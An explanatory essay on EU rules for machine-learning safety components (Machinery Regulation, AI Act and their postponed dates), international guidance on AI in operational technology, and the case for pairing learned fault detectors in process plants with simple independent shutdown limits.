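European law applies to machine makers whether or not they follow these standards. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (European Union, 2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The two sets of rules are never valid at the same time, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, two of which involve AI. These are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in.

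If "self-evolving" covers only models that keep learning after sale, an autoencoder that the manufacturer trained and then froze would escape compulsory outside assessment, although it is just as hard to interpret. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four European associations of equipment makers complained that the term's meaning was unsettled and asked for a delay of at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025 that outside assessment is crucial for such machines. A new version of the industry paper, published in March 2026, omitted the request for a delay without explanation.

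The regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that a machine is safe, but it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require an interpretable model. Machines with self-evolving control systems must stay within their defined task and movement space. They must also record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer can show this data to the authorities. A log of sensor readings and decisions would help an investigator reconstruct an accident, but it doesn't have to include the reasons for those decisions.

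### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act covers understanding in more detail. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include two groups of industrial safety components. Those in Annex III protect road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Those under Annex I are parts of products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as some pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

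Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for its users "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The European Commission's summary of Article 14 adds that oversight should be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

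The Act therefore requires both understanding and performance, but doesn't set a threshold for either. The duty in Article 13 concerns the output, so a developer could probably meet it with a black box that comes with documented error rates, a description of when it fails and clear instructions. Article 13 mentions features that help explain the output only "where applicable". The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but this right doesn't cover the safety components of utilities.

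These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were late:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, safety components of utilities | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, safety components of products such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
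| AI requirements for machinery | 2 August 2027, in the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, in the Machinery Regulation |

The last row reflects a change in the law as well as the date. KAN, the German commission that deals with occupational safety in standards, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that a late, long-contested amendment in the Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules. The European Commission now has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on transparency, oversight and accuracy. Until it does, manufacturers may follow AI Act standards to show that they comply.

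Two trade-union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object to the gap this leaves. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, they imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. Nothing explains the failure, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data caused it. They argue that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. Their concern is reasonable, although the Machinery Regulation's own rules on records and outside assessment will apply from January 2027 if the brake counts as self-evolving.

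The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The explanatory text excludes AI used solely for performance optimisation, convenience or the "non-safety related aspects" of quality control. A crimp monitor that only keeps bad joints out of car radio wiring is therefore outside the definition. An advisory detector at a power station is harder to classify. Its maker may say it only improves efficiency, but if operators depend on it to notice a dangerous leak, its failure could endanger them.

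A detector already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin is also exempt until its design changes significantly. This spares plants from replacing equipment that works, but it may discourage makers from improving outdated detectors.

### Guidance for people who run plants

Most of these rules concern whoever builds the detector. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and partner agencies from the US and five other countries published voluntary advice for owners of critical infrastructure. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC) covers the use of AI in the computers that control physical equipment.

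The agencies ask for both performance and interpretability, but put much more weight on performance. They tell owners to keep validating the AI, learn which states it fails in, and compare its false positives with the base rate of true ones. They also tell owners to set thresholds for returning the plant to a system without AI. They ask owners to explore interpretable models or explanation tools "where possible". The agencies note that these tools mainly help developers, and say it is an open question whether they would be adequate for industrial control.

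They also tell owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If owners do choose AI, they are told to give staff other ways to check it, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This is sound advice because an independent measurement, unlike an attribution, can show that the detector is wrong.

Their worked example, an AI that should predict generator failures 30 days ahead, is less demanding than the principles. It succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improves equipment effectiveness by 10%. The example sets no target for missed failures and says false alarms must be "rare" without giving a number. A system could meet all three targets by catching common, inexpensive failures while missing the rare dangerous one.

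The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because these models can produce plausible but made-up answers.

### Is proof of performance enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued for putting performance first in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Medicine has also adopted treatments because a theory explained why they should work, and trials later showed that they did not. London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining how. He would allow each system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate and reliable.

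Much of this applies to fault detection. Attributions for the Tennessee Eastman Process described the detector well but missed the root variables, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a detector works. Explanations of alarms also can't help with missed faults, the most serious errors for a shutdown system, because a missed fault raises no alarm to explain. In the forklift example, the colleague needed a working brake, and an explanation could only have helped afterwards, when someone had to decide who was responsible and how to prevent a recurrence.

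London's position is hard to apply to reactors because serious emergencies are too rare to supply enough evidence. A drug trial can enrol thousands of people with the same disease, but if a reactor has a serious emergency once in ten years, collecting the 2,995 emergencies needed for SIL 3 would take about 30,000 years. A company with 100 identical reactors would still need about 300 years, and could not change the catalyst, replace a pump or retrain the detector during that time. Strictly, a retrained detector is a new one, so the count would have to restart.

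A simulator can run 20 programmed disturbances 150 times each overnight, but the resulting 3,000 emergencies cover only 20 types of disturbance. Results can also be much worse outside the simulator, as Hartung and colleagues found on their distillation plant.

A readable rule can partly make up for missing data. An engineer who reads "shut down if the pressure exceeds 3,000 kilopascals" knows what the rule will do at every pressure, including pressures the plant has never reached. The engineer still needs to know how much pressure the vessel can withstand, but can learn that from the vessel's design and from pressure tests, without data on past explosions.

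This advantage shrinks as readable models get larger. An engineer can confirm that higher pressure never lowers the alarm score in an additive model with eight curves, but not that the model will catch every leak. Post hoc explanations offer even less, because they describe decisions on readings already tried. The lack of data is therefore a good reason to prefer models that are interpretable by design, but a weak reason to add SHAP to a black box.

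Mathematical proof is another option, and it doesn't require anyone to follow the model's reasoning. In 2017 Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of small neural networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. Such a proof might establish that a network always gives a certain kind of advice when another aircraft is in a certain region. Similarly, an engineer could try to prove that a fault detector always raises an alarm when a reactor is above a given temperature. But the engineer must first define the property precisely, which is easy for a temperature limit and very hard for the sound of a damaged bearing. If the property is simple enough to write as a limit, the plant could also set an ordinary alarm at that limit.

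London's argument is therefore strongest where faults are common and easy to verify. A factory can cut open a few hundred crimped joints and count how many bad ones its detector missed, and an explanation would add little to that. No practical test can establish a detector's failure rate for an emergency that happens once in a plant's lifetime, so the assessor has to rely partly on the design.

### Let the detector advise and a simple limit decide

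Engineers usually keep the learned detector out of the shutdown system. The detector monitors the plant's data, warns the operators and may recommend an action. A separate system, with its own sensor and valve, shuts the plant down if a critical quantity passes a set limit. TR 5469 covers a similar arrangement, in which a conventional safety function guards equipment run by AI, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* includes it in the scope of the guidance in TR 5469's successor.

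Even the Tennessee Eastman simulator has such limits. The reactor normally runs at about 2,700 kilopascals and 120 °C, and the simulated plant shuts down above 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C. An autoencoder that monitors all 52 variables might detect a fault while the pressure is still normal. If it misses the fault, the plant still shuts down when the pressure passes the limit, whether the cause is a sticking valve, a change in the feed or something nobody anticipated.

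This makes proof of performance much less of a problem, because the safety calculation doesn't have to depend on the learned detector. Nobody has to show that the detector fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies. False alarms distract the operators but don't stop production. Engineers can retrain the detector every month without having the shutdown system approved again. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network, which makes it easier to keep the detector separate from the shutdown system.

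IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to process plants, also makes the accuracy gap less important for safety. It generally limits the risk reduction engineers can claim for a protection layer in the ordinary control system to a factor of ten. A detector that catches 96% of faults and one that catches 99% would both be held to that limit, even if operators always responded correctly. The extra three percentage points may still save a good deal of money by preventing breakdowns, but they don't allow the plant to install a weaker shutdown system.

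An engineer can also let the learned detector trigger a shutdown but never prevent one. A fault it misses then does no more harm than it would have without the detector. False alarms can still do harm, because stopping and restarting a plant is expensive and carries its own risks.

The arrangement works less well if operators come to depend on the detector. Suppose a plant has ten upsets a year, the operators correct nine, and the shutdown system, which fails 1 time in 100, handles the tenth. The shutdown system will then fail in an emergency about once in 100 years. If a good new detector helps the operators correct 99% of upsets, that falls to about once in 1,000 years. But if the operators then stop watching for themselves, and changes in the plant reduce the detector to catching half of the upsets, the shutdown system is needed five times a year and fails about once in 20 years. That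 is five times as often as before the detector was installed, although the shutdown system itself has not changed.

CISA and its partners warn about this loss of skill and attention. One of their remedies is to monitor the AI's output with statistical process control, the method behind Shewhart charts. Such a chart could show that a detector has begun to raise far more or far fewer alarms than usual, but not that it has stopped recognising one rare fault.

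A limit can also act too late, because it responds only once the critical quantity has moved. Some reactions speed up as they get hotter, and by the time the temperature reaches the limit, there may be too little time for the valves to close and the cooling to take effect. Moving the limit closer to normal operation gives more time but causes more unnecessary shutdowns. An early warning from a learned detector would be most valuable in such cases, and hard to replace with anything simpler.

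A limit also can't detect a fault that doesn't affect the reading it is applied to. If a pressure sensor sticks at a normal value, the limit will never trigger a shutdown. Plants often guard against this by installing three sensors and shutting down when any two exceed the limit. Duplicating sensors this way doesn't help when a pipe slowly corrodes from the inside, because pressure, temperature and flow all stay normal until it leaks. A network trained on ultrasound or vibration might detect the thinning wall. If the plant has no other protection against that leak, people's safety depends on the network, and the plant still needs to show how often the network fails, even if it calls the network an adviser.
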